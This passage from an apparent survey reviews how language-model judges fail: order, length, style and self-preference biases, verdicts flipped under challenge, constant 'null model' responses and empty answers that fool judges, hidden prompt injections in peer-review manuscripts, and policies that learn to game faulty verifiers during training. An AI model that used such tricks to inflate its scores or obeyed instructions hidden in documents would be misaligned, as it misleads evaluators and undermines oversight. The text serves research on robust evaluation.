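JudgeBench is harder, because its labels record which answer is objectively correct. In *JudgeBench* (2024), a judge built on GPT-4o was right only 56.57% of the time. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including models released as late as March 2026. These are some of their results:

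| Judge | Agreement with people, MT-Bench | Accuracy, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 96.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 95.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 66.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 81.2% |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 66.7% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 64.5% |

The best judges now get most of the hard items right, but MT-Bench hardly separates them from much weaker judges. Norman and colleagues switched off the built-in reasoning of several models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, so these models might do better with it on.

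They recommend reporting Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. On MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro's kappa was only 0.51, although its agreement rate was 84.9%. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but with *p*ₑ at one third, 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of 0.77. Ties probably explain much of the remaining difference, because the agreement rate excludes pairs that people called a tie and kappa appears to include them.

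### Leniency in rubric-based grading

Some biases shift every score by the same amount. A judge that gives every answer one point too many will let too many answers pass, but the extra point won't change how it ranks them. Other biases depend on a feature of the text, such as its length, and a writer or a training program can exploit these by changing that feature.

A judge's leniency can raise some grades more than others. Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, had Qwen 2.5 72B grade students' short answers to science questions. The prompt contained the question, a reference answer and the grading guidelines. The model matched the human grade 76% of the time with two possible grades and 57% with five. It was generally more lenient than people and often graded irrelevant answers as "partially correct". This leniency helps irrelevant answers but can't raise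 the grades of answers that already deserve the top grade.

Deng and colleagues also tried leaving uncertain cases to people. They ran the judge ten times on each answer and kept the grade only if enough runs agreed, so a grade that was too lenient in every run could still be kept. As they raised the required agreement from 55% to 95%, accuracy on a five-grade scale rose from 59.3% to 64.1%, but the share of answers for which they kept a grade fell from 92.8% to 54%.

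Replacing words with synonyms lowered accuracy more than typing errors or paraphrasing did. But Deng and colleagues examined two failures and found that a replacement could change the meaning or break the grammar, so accuracy may have dropped partly because the judge correctly marked down damaged answers.

### Order of presentation

Zheng and colleagues tested whether the order of answers affects a judge's verdict. They used GPT-3.5 to generate two similar answers to each question and showed them to judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases and otherwise mostly chose whichever answer came first. Claude-v1 was consistent in only 24% of cases and chose whichever answer came first in 75%. When the researchers renamed the assistants in the prompt, that 75% fell to 11%, so Claude-v1 had partly been favouring the name "Assistant A".

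The usual correction for position bias is to ask the judge twice, swapping the order of the two texts, and count a win only if both verdicts agree. Otherwise the result is a tie. Choosing the order at random takes only one query per comparison, and the bias averages out over many comparisons. A writer doesn't control the order, so this bias is hard to exploit if the benchmark uses either method.

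Order bias persists in some current judges. Norman and colleagues showed judges each pair of answers in both orders and measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50%. The difference was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Qwen's verdicts were almost perfectly repeatable (0.992, where 1 is perfect) because it made the same biased choice each time. A judge with a small average bias can still change its verdicts when the answers are swapped, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the average. For the median judge, swapping the answers changed 9% of verdicts on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench.

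Whether a judge favors the first or second answer can depend on the task. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini mostly chose the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. When it compared summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), it chose the second in 83% of the comparisons where swapping the order changed its verdict. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 87%, although its bias on MT-Bench was only 4.1 points. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) also found significant order bias in eight models that judged legal arguments.

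Soumik (2026) concludes more optimistically in *Judging the Judges* that order bias is now negligible, but the test used pairs of identical answers. A judge that detects that the answers are identical can declare a tie. Judges in 2023 already did this, despite their strong order bias on answers that differed.

Reading a judge's verdict from its first token can exaggerate position bias, the tendency to favor an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. To save time, researchers sometimes compare the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the first token instead of letting the judge write its response. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, studied 924 pairs of answers on which the judge would not have begun with a verdict. Swapping the order of the answers changed 89.7% of the verdicts read from the first token, but only 47.5% of those read from the finished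 text.

A verdict that changes when the answers are swapped is less likely to be right. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges were right on 60–69% of JudgeBench pairs when the verdict stayed the same after a swap and on 47–51% when it changed. But treating every pair with a changed verdict as a tie can discard correct verdicts. Soumik found that swapping slightly improved agreement with people on MT-Bench but lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 11 points on LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better and a tie counts as wrong. *Tampered ML* (2026) asked models to choose between a sound research design and one with a planted flaw. When Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly in only one order, its explanation identified the flaw 92% of the time, so most of these correct choices were not lucky guesses.

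### Length

A writer can easily pad an answer to get a higher rating from a judge that favors length. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, and put the new list in front of the old one. As judges, Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 preferred it 8.7% of the time.

GPT-4 Turbo, the judge in AlpacaEval, was easier to influence. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed that a system could raise its win rate from 50% to 64.3% merely because its prompt asked for as much detail as possible. They proposed to estimate what the win rate would be if both responses had the same length. They fitted this regression to the judge's verdicts:

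*P*(*m* wins) = σ( (θₘ − θ_b) + φ · tanh(Δ/*s*) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) · γₓ )

Here σ is the sigmoid function. The first term is the general difference in quality between the two systems. In the second term, Δ is the difference in length, *s* is its standard deviation, and φ is the strength of the length effect. Because tanh levels off, each additional paragraph matters less than the one before. The third term accounts for the difficulty γₓ of instruction *x*, which may affect the two systems differently.

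To get the corrected win rate, the program sets the length term to zero and averages the resulting probabilities. Suppose the first and third terms sum to −0.5, φ is 1, and *m*'s response is longer by one standard deviation. The length term is tanh(1) = 0.76, so the predicted chance of winning is σ(0.26), or 56%. Without the length term, it is σ(−0.5), or 38%.

These are the win rates for two systems with different instructions about length:

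| System | Version | Concise | Standard | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Original | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Corrected | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Claude 2.1 | Original | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |
| Claude 2.1 | Corrected | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |

The correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where users vote on anonymous responses, from 0.94 to 0.98 (*p* = 0.07 for the difference).

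A developer might be able to game the correction by cutting short only the responses that a system did badly on. The regression might then attribute the losses to length and remove them from the score. Dubois and colleagues therefore penalise large values of φ, so that the regression attributes poor results to the system first. Even so, *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) found that changing the requested length moved one system's corrected win rate between 23% and 29%. Part of such a change may reflect a real difference in quality, because the regression doesn't distinguish padding from useful detail.

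Recent tests disagree about how much length still matters. Norman and colleagues correlated the difference in length with the verdict on MT-Bench and found values below 0.011 for all 21 judges. This is surprisingly low, since people often prefer longer answers and a judge that agrees with them should show some correlation. Soumik used 50 pairs in which the longer answer added elaboration but no new facts, along with pairs that differed only in formatting. A score of 1 means the judge always chose the longer or formatted answer, and −1 means it always chose the other:

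| Judge | Longer answer | Formatted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |

Norman and colleagues reported almost no length bias for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama, but both judges preferred the padded answers in Soumik's controlled pairs. Those pairs are better evidence of how a judge treats padding, although a single model wrote all the padding. None of the corrections Soumik tried reduced length bias in every judge.

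### Formatting and style

The formatted answers in Soumik's test used markdown, which produces headings, bullet points and bold type. Formatting may make answers easier for some readers, so two people also judged 30 of the pairs. They chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while every model judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's bias from 0.76 to 0.60 and Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.68 to 0.49. Removing the formatting before judging should work better, except where the formatting is part of the task.

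Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) examined style more broadly in *Style Outweighs Substance*. They asked each judge to rate answers to the 500 questions in the Arena-Hard benchmark on five criteria and to state an overall preference. Across the systems, and averaged over four judges, the overall score correlated at 0.999 with style, 0.88 with correctness, 0.73 with safety and 0.11 with conciseness. This doesn't prove that style determined the verdicts, because the same judge gave all the ratings and may have rated style highly in answers it already preferred.

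A second experiment altered the answers of the best-performing system:

| Change | Fall in score |
|---|---|
| Made repetitive and bland | 8% |
| Made one important fact wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as much as possible | 63% |
| Rewrote in a sarcastic tone | 96% |

The changes differ in size, since a sarcastic tone affects the whole answer and the factual error affects only one claim. Even so, a developer seeking a higher score would gain more by improving the tone than by correcting the error. Feuer and colleagues observed that a fine-tuned model with only 8 billion parameters ranked above GPT-4 on this benchmark with answers that were "verbose, didactic, blandly polite". Even a constant response that ignores the question can win a benchmark.

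### Preference for the judge's own answers

Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than people did, and that Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher. They found that GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and considered the data too limited to determine whether the bias was real.

A judge may also prefer its own answers because they are better, and *Play Favorites* (2025) warns that comparing its scores for its own and other answers can mistake quality for bias. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares each score with a gold judgement, a separate estimate of the answer's quality:

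bias = judge's score for its own answer − gold score

A judge that is lenient toward every system would also get a positive value, so it helps to calculate the same difference for other systems' answers.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models answered medical questions and then ranked all eight answers. On average, each judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. The two Qwen models favoured their own answers despite coming last in the combined ranking, and quality can hardly explain that preference. The bias varies a lot between models. In *UDA* (2025), it ranged from −38% to +90% on Arena-Hard, so some judges rated their own answers lower than other judges did. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that judges that process images as well as text also tend to favour their own answers, and that length influences them more than order.

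Language models may favour their own text because it is familiar to them. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) cites work from 2024 in which models that were better at recognising their own text favoured it more. A cheat might be able to exploit this by having the judge's model rewrite an answer. Switching to another judge from the same company may not help, since *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites several studies in which judges favoured models from their own family. Judges from other companies are a better choice, though they may share some of the same errors.

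### Claimed authority and verdicts that change under challenge

Most benchmarks record the judge's first verdict, but in a conversation someone can dispute it. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, tested this with 100 pairs of answers and two judges, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. When they repeated the question, 2 of 200 verdicts changed, and when they neutrally asked the judge to reconsider, none changed. They then argued for the rejected answer by expressing doubt, claiming that outside experts disagreed, or giving reasons. This reversed 49% of the verdicts overall and 74% when they claimed expert disagreement.

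The judges' confidence ratings did not help identify the fragile verdicts, because they were always between 70 and 100 out of 100. Verdicts were reversed more often for pairs on which the two judges had originally disagreed (75%) than for other pairs (43%).

Challenging the judges' verdicts corrected some errors but introduced more. Where human preferences were available, the judges changed 54% of their wrong verdicts and 45% of their correct ones. Because most verdicts were initially correct, 64% of the changes were for the worse. Claims that experts disagreed lowered the judges' agreement with human preferences from 67% to 48%.

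Dutta and Moharir also ran a version in which the challenge favoured one of the two answers regardless of the judge's first verdict. Only 19.4% of verdicts changed, or 31.7% when the challenger claimed that experts disagreed, and agreement with people fell by at most 3.3 points. The judges chose the favoured answer no more often than after a neutral request. Dutta and Moharir conclude that a challenge can change a verdict without letting the challenger choose which answer wins.

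That is hard to reconcile with their main result. About half of the challenges in this version should have opposed the first verdict. If 49% of those had succeeded and the other verdicts had stayed the same, the judges would have chosen the favoured answer about 75% of the time, but they chose it only 49.4% of the time. The evidence that these judges change their verdicts when challenged is therefore stronger than the evidence for any estimate of how far a challenger can control the result.

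Dutta and Moharir suggest requiring the judge to identify a specific error in its evaluation before it changes a verdict. They have not tested this, and a judge might invent an error to justify the change.

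## Worthless responses that language-model judges accept

Dutta and Moharir argued with their judge models after the first verdict. Someone trying to cheat the judge can instead put the argument in the response being judged, so that the model reads it before giving any verdict.

### One stream of text

According to Al Masoud and colleagues, the judge processes its whole prompt, including the candidate, as a single sequence of tokens. Labels or quotation marks may show where the candidate begins and ends, but these are also tokens, and a candidate can contain similar ones. A sentence in the candidate can therefore influence the verdict much as a sentence in the instructions does. BLEU doesn't have this problem because it only counts the candidate's words.

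A text can also pass because it looks like an answer. The judge produces the most probable verdict given everything in its prompt, and the outline of a solution may make "correct" probable even if the solution is missing.

### Summaries that praise themselves

UniEval (2022) evaluates text using yes-or-no questions. To score a summary's coherence, it gives a fine-tuned version of T5 the summary and a question about whether it is coherent, then bases the score on the probability of "Yes". It scores consistency, fluency and relevance the same way and averages the four scores.

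He et al. replaced real summaries of news articles with a sentence that praised the summary but contained nothing from the article. One version called the summary coherent, consistent and relevant, while a vaguer one just called it good.

| Score | Human summaries | Praise naming the criteria | Vaguer praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniEval, overall | 0.864 | 0.905 | 0.838 |
| Coherence | 0.897 | 0.903 | 0.777 |
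| Consistency | 0.859 | 0.857 | 0.756 |
| Fluency | 0.919 | 0.959 | 0.962 |
| Relevance | 0.781 | 0.900 | 0.856 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.286 | 0.126 | 0.098 |

The sentence deserves its high fluency score because it is good English. But its relevance score accounts for almost three quarters of its lead over the human summaries, and a sentence that never mentions the article's subject can't be relevant to the article.

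He et al. were surprised, because UniEval learned from examples of good and bad text and was not trained to follow instructions. They suspect that the model was only making its output consistent with its input. If the text already contains a "yes", another "yes" becomes more likely.

They suggest using ROUGE to detect such text, since its ROUGE score fell by more than half. This requires a reference, and correct paraphrases can also score low, so a low score doesn't prove cheating. Fragments of the article scored well on ROUGE in Mu and Lim's experiment, so a cheat could probably evade the check by adding the praise to such fragments.

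### Null models

A null model is a program that returns the same text for every instruction. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) submitted null models to three chatbot benchmarks, all judged by GPT-4 Turbo. They assumed that an attacker could query the judge but could not see its parameters or the benchmark's questions.

Plain self-praise no longer worked. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the version with the length correction, it won less than 1% of comparisons, and so did a direct order to choose the response. A response that imitated the layout of the judge's own prompt did much better. GPT-4 Turbo apparently lost track of where the candidate ended and evaluated an invented comparison inside it instead of the real one. Zheng and colleagues wrote one such response by hand, then used an automatic search to improve it:

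| Benchmark | Best verified system | Constant response, by hand | Constant response, after search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled win rate | 57.5% | 76.8% | 86.5% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, original win rate | 51.3% | 59.5% | 76.9% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto, win rate | 82.6% | 67.2% | 83.0% |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 8.96 | 7.75 | 9.55 |

The constant response beat the best verified system of the time in every comparison, although it answered none of the questions. The length correction raised its win rate from 76.9% to 86.5%, because the response was short and the correction adjusts scores in favor of short responses. Keeping the benchmark's questions secret would not have helped, since the search for the response used questions from a public dataset instead.

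The handwritten response hardly worked on two Llama 3 judges, with length-controlled win rates of 2.9% for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.4% for the 70-billion-parameter one. Zheng and colleagues suggest that these models did not follow instructions well enough to be misled by it. After a search against each judge, the win rates rose to 95.4% and 95.1%. Llama 3 70B was vulnerable even though it matched human preferences about as often as GPT-4 did (68.8% against 69.2%).

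Zheng and colleagues also tried two defences. The first was a perplexity filter, which rejected a response if any stretch of 32 tokens had higher perplexity under GPT-2 than every such stretch in GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary responses. The handwritten response passed this filter. The second was to keep the judge's real prompt secret and publish only reworded versions. With Llama 3 8B as the judge, a search on the reworded versions still produced a response that won 92.1% of the time under the real prompt.

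A person who read a few of these responses would notice the trick at once, and a program could find it by counting identical responses. Zheng and colleagues also appended their text to real GPT-3.5 answers, and the search then raised win rates with the Llama 3 judges above 90%. Counting identical responses would miss this version, but checking for repeated passages should find it.

### Empty answers marked correct

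Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that judges often accept responses that contain no answer, even when they have a correct answer to compare with. They discovered this when a model they were training against a judge began to produce almost nothing but opening phrases.

In the main test by Zhao and colleagues, the judge received a question, a reference answer and a response, and had to decide whether the response's final answer matched the reference. They used ten responses that contained no answer. Some were a blank space or a punctuation mark, and others were short phrases announcing a solution, written in four languages. The prompt for general-purpose models included an instruction to reject any unclear or incomplete solution.

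The table gives the share of these responses that each judge accepted. Multi-subject and NaturalReasoning cover many fields, while GSM8K contains grade-school arithmetic, MATH high-school problems, and AIME competition problems. The last column shows the highest acceptance rate for any one response on any one dataset.

| Judge | Multi-subject | NaturalReasoning | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
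| o1 | 0.9% | 4.8% | 17.6% | 6.3% | 0.4% | 37.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.7% | 2.6% | 4.7% | 25.6% | 28.2% | 57.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.0% | 15.2% | 12.8% | 22.1% | 3.9% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 20.2% | 21.5% | 17.5% | 3.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 51.4% | 62.3% | 87.6% | 78.7% | 54.0% | 90.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 66.2% | 76.6% | 83.4% | 87.7% | 89.1% | 95.1% |

The two strongest judges did very well on some datasets and badly on others. OpenAI's o1 accepted only 0.4% of the worthless responses to AIME problems but 17.6% of those to much easier arithmetic problems. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 0.7% of those to the multi-subject questions, but on MATH it marked a blank space correct 57.7% of the time. A low acceptance rate on one dataset is therefore poor evidence that a judge is safe on another.

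Blocking a list of known phrases would not be enough either. Zhao and colleagues tried six other phrases with similar meanings on GPT-4o, which accepted one of them on half of the GSM8K problems.

### Why larger judges can be worse

Qwen2.5 72B accepted far more empty responses than the 7B version. Of the seven sizes tested, the 7B and 14B models best combined few false positives with high agreement with GPT-4o. The smallest model, at 0.5B, accepted the fewest empty responses, but its verdicts were nearly useless because their agreement with GPT-4o's was barely above chance (kappa of 0.10).

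Zhao and colleagues suspect that large models solve the problem themselves and then compare the reference with their own answer instead of with the response. They saw Claude Sonnet 4 do this occasionally. If they are right, an empty response passes because the judge hardly uses it, so the response doesn't need to contain instructions to the judge.

Zhao and colleagues tested the idea by removing the question from the prompt, so that the judge had nothing to solve. The rate for Qwen2.5 72B fell from 87.6% to 0% on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. On NaturalReasoning it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so self-solving can't be the whole explanation there. They recommend leaving out the question when judging mathematics, but for open-ended questions the judge often needs it to decide whether two differently worded answers are equivalent.

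### Reasoning and voting

Asking a judge to reason step by step, or taking a majority vote over several verdicts, often makes a judge more accurate. Zhao and colleagues tried both together, with five verdicts for each response. These are the average false-positive rates on the easiest and hardest mathematics datasets:

| Judge | GSM8K, direct verdict | GSM8K, reasoning and vote | AIME, direct verdict | AIME, reasoning and vote |
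|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.8% | 87.6% | 3.9% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 87.6% | 95.5% | 54.0% | 38.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.1% | 77.9% | 82.0% | 7.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 83.4% | 96.7% | 89.1% | 57.4% |

Reasoning and voting greatly improved Llama 3 8B's judgments on AIME but made Qwen2.5 7B's far worse on GSM8K. Zhao and colleagues conclude only that the effect depends on the model and the subject, but the pattern fits their idea about self-solving. Step-by-step reasoning lets a judge work out the answer itself, which even a small model can often do for grade-school arithmetic but rarely for competition problems. The judge may then treat the response as if it contained that answer.

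Majority voting removes only random errors, because it makes whichever verdict the judge already favours more likely. Suppose a judge accepts an empty response to a certain question 70% of the time. If its verdicts are independent, a majority of five will accept the response 84% of the time. Voting would help if the rate were 30%, since the majority would then accept the response only 16% of the time.

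Using different judges helps less than you would expect from their number, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judges together were worth only about two independent votes.

### Training a judge on truncated answers

To fix this, Zhao and colleagues trained a judge on many responses that begin well but contain no answer. They started from an existing set of 160,000 responses, each with a question, a reference and a verdict, then picked 20,000 of the questions at random and had GPT-4o-mini write step-by-step solutions. They kept only the first sentence of each solution, which usually restates the task, and labelled it as an incorrect response. None of the ten test responses appeared among these examples.

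They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on all 180,000 examples and called the results Master-RMs. The table compares the smaller one with two models of the same size:

| Judge | Empty responses accepted, average | Highest | Agreement with people (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Fine-tuned on the 160,000 | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| Master-RM, fine-tuned on all 180,000 | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

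The larger Master-RM accepted 0.8% of worthless responses on average and agreed with human graders at a kappa of 0.87. The new judges therefore did not become reliable simply by rejecting more answers. The agreement figures come from 500 ordinary responses that five of the researchers graded.

Most of the improvement came before the truncated answers were added. Fine-tuning on the original 160,000 examples had already reduced the average to 1.1%, although the fine-tuned models also used a different prompt. Adding the 20,000 truncated answers mainly removed the remaining weak spots, such as a rate of about 11% for one opening phrase on NaturalReasoning. The verdicts in the original set came from Qwen2.5 72B, which accepted two thirds of the empty responses in the main test. Fine-tuning on these verdicts didn't reproduce this weakness, presumably because the set consists largely of ordinary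 attempts at an answer.

Zhao and colleagues tested short, fixed responses. They did not test phrases that typically end a solution, such as claims to have checked the result, and left these to future work. A cheat could also search for text that fools a particular judge. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which tokens found this way raised false-positive rates above 90% for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. They call these rates an upper bound. Adding more realistic tokens to responses gave rates of 27.5% to 58% for judges built on Llama and at most 23% for those built on Qwen and Gemma.

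Another option is a discriminative verifier, which outputs a score directly instead of writing a verdict. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, discriminative verifiers resisted simple patterns that fooled verdict-writing verifiers up to 77.9% of the time.

### Judges released in 2026

The newest judge in Zhao and colleagues' test dates from May 2025. Later models make few mistakes on some tests. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), GPT-5.5 made no errors on about 250 items when given a basic prompt. Claude Sonnet 5 made eight errors, one of them lenient, and Gemini 3.7 Flash made 13, all lenient. A longer prompt raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's errors from one to 44, most of them too strict.

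A judge with high benchmark accuracy can still accept empty responses. Qwen2.5 72B scored 94.3% on VerifyBench, a benchmark of reference-based judging, but accepted most of Zhao and colleagues' empty responses.

Wording alone can raise the score that newer models give a scientific paper. Gal (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, tested rewriting a paper's abstract without changing its scientific content. On a 10-point scale, the strongest method raised ratings by 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer and by 0.88 with GPT-5.4 Mini. It succeeded for about 38% of papers, and for more than half of those that the AI reviewer had first recommended rejecting. Scores for soundness and significance also rose.

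These papers were not worthless, so the result doesn't show that the newer models would accept an empty answer. But it may matter more in practice, because a rewritten abstract looks like ordinary editing. The rewriting took about five minutes and cost about a dollar for a ten-page paper, and the author didn't need to know which model would review it.

### Hidden instructions in peer review

Some authors have tried a cruder method on real reviewers by hiding instructions in their manuscripts, usually in white or tiny type, in case a reviewer gives the file to a chatbot. Schneier's *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers* quotes a July 2025 report that found such instructions in 17 articles, whose lead authors came from 14 institutions. Most of the articles were in computer science. The instructions were one to three sentences long and typically demanded a favourable review without criticism.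 According to Smithsonian magazine, *Nature* then independently found 18 such preprints, whose authors listed affiliations with 44 institutions in 11 countries.

These counts cover attempts, not successes, and probably miss some. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) notes that authors could include an instruction during review and delete it before publication. It identifies four types of instruction, ranging from simple orders for praise to detailed schemes for evaluating the manuscript. It rejects the defence that the instructions were traps for reviewers who broke a ban on AI, since they consistently favoured the authors, but it allows that some authors may have copied them naively. Elsevier forbids AI in peer review, while Springer Nature allows limited use if reviewers disclose it.

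Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reports that hidden instructions have since appeared in published papers. In November 2026, Taylor & Francis retracted an article from a biomedical engineering journal after readers found a hidden instruction in its data availability statement. The authors confirmed that they had added it to the revised manuscript, according to Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by journal after investigation*.

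Conference organisers have used the same weakness to catch reviewers who use language models. For the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), they hid an instruction in every submitted paper to include two particular phrases in the review. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that most of the leading models they tested shortly before the deadline followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. This is direct evidence that 2026 models still treat text in a document as instructions. But the organisers asked only for harmless phrases, and a model might be less likely to follow an instruction to praise a bad paper.

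Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use* reports that about 2% of authors, who also had to review other submissions, were caught this way and had their own papers rejected. The share of reviewers who broke the rule was probably higher, since a reviewer could remove the instruction or edit the review, and some models ignored the instruction.

NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, did the same in 2026, and some reviewers objected that it treated them as suspects. The Scientist's *A Trap for AI Use in Peer Reviews Sparks Controversy* (2026) describes a reviewer who mistook the hidden text for cheating by a paper's authors. He saw the text after converting the paper to another format and rejected the paper, but withdrew the accusation after finding hidden text in a second paper.

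## What happens when a model is trained against a judge or a rubric

A judge's false positives do more damage when its verdicts serve as a training reward, because training makes the model produce more of whatever the judge accepts. Many reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a verifier gives each response a reward of 1 if it accepts the response and 0 if it doesn't. The verifier may be a program that compares the final answer with a reference or runs tests, or it may be a language-model judge. As with other scores, training uses how far each reward lies above or below the average for its group of responses.

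### The verifier error model

Let *a* be the false-positive rate, the share of wrong responses that the verifier accepts, and *b* the false-negative rate, the share of correct responses that it rejects. A wrong response then earns *a* on average, and a correct one earns 1 − *b*. The difference between them is

*J* = (1 − *b*) − *a* = 1 − *a* − *b*

A perfect verifier has a *J* of 1. Only this difference matters for learning, because subtracting the group average removes any reward that right and wrong responses have in common.

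Gupta and Joshi cite a language-model verifier with *a* = 0.336 and *b* = 0.162 on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Its *J* is 1 − 0.336 − 0.162 = 0.502. Suppose a quarter of the policy's responses are correct:

| | Perfect verifier | This verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward, correct response | 1 | 0.838 |
| Average reward, wrong response | 0 | 0.336 |
| Average reward, whole group | 0.25 | 0.46 |
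| Correct response minus group average | +0.75 | +0.38 |
| Wrong response minus group average | −0.25 | −0.13 |

Both values in the last two rows are about half what they should be, so the policy still learns in the right direction, but more slowly. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which changes the scale again. A rule-based checker tested on the same problems rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so its *J* was 0.896.

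A developer who knows *a* and *b* can correct for them by replacing each reward with (reward − *a*)/*J*. In the example, an accepted response then gets 1.32 and a rejected one gets −0.67, so the average reward is exactly 1 for correct responses and 0 for wrong ones. But the corrected rewards vary more from one response to the next, and this variation grows as *J* shrinks.

### Random errors

The model predicts slow learning when *J* is positive, no learning when it is 0, and a policy that gets worse when it is negative. Experiments with random errors mostly match these predictions. Gupta and Joshi describe one in which 40% of the questions had reversed rewards, giving a *J* of about 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct.

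Other models tolerate less error. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the questions had reversed rewards, although a *J* of 0.4 should only have slowed its learning. False positives also seem to do more harm than false negatives. In a coding experiment with two verifiers that both had a *J* of 0.3, the policy scored 14.6 with the one that made mostly false positives and 16.0 with the other, compared with 20.8 without errors.

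Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 when trained with completely random rewards, compared with 29.1 points from correct ones. Models from other families improved little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause, but some suspect that the model had already seen the problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, it reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. This is a reason for caution about the whole field, because 44 of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey used a Qwen model.

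### Errors that the policy can trigger

The error model assumes that the chance of an error depends only on whether the response is correct. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call such errors random. They call an error systematic if its chance depends on another feature of the response, such as a keyword, which the policy can learn to produce or avoid.

To compare the two, they trained small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which a program can check every answer exactly. They then added one kind of error at a time to the checker. The table gives the share of correct answers on 500 new sums after training:

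| Error added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects responses with a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
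| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |

Rewarding the word "python" reduced Qwen's accuracy from 20.6% before training to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% in the error-free run. The model learned to write something like a Python program followed by an invented output, rather than simply insert the word into its usual solution. For the sum above, the invented output was −33.054 instead of 79.637. Early in training, an ordinary solution was correct only about one time in five, while a response containing "python" always received a reward of 1, so training favoured the fake programs.

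"Certainly" did less harm because the model could put it in front of an ordinary solution. However, once every response in a group earns a reward of 1, subtracting the group's average leaves 0 for all of them, and the model has nothing to learn from. Accuracy therefore stopped rising well below that of the error-free run.

To predict which of these will happen, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger *t*:

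*C*(*t*) = average of *A*(*y*) over the responses *y* that contain *t*

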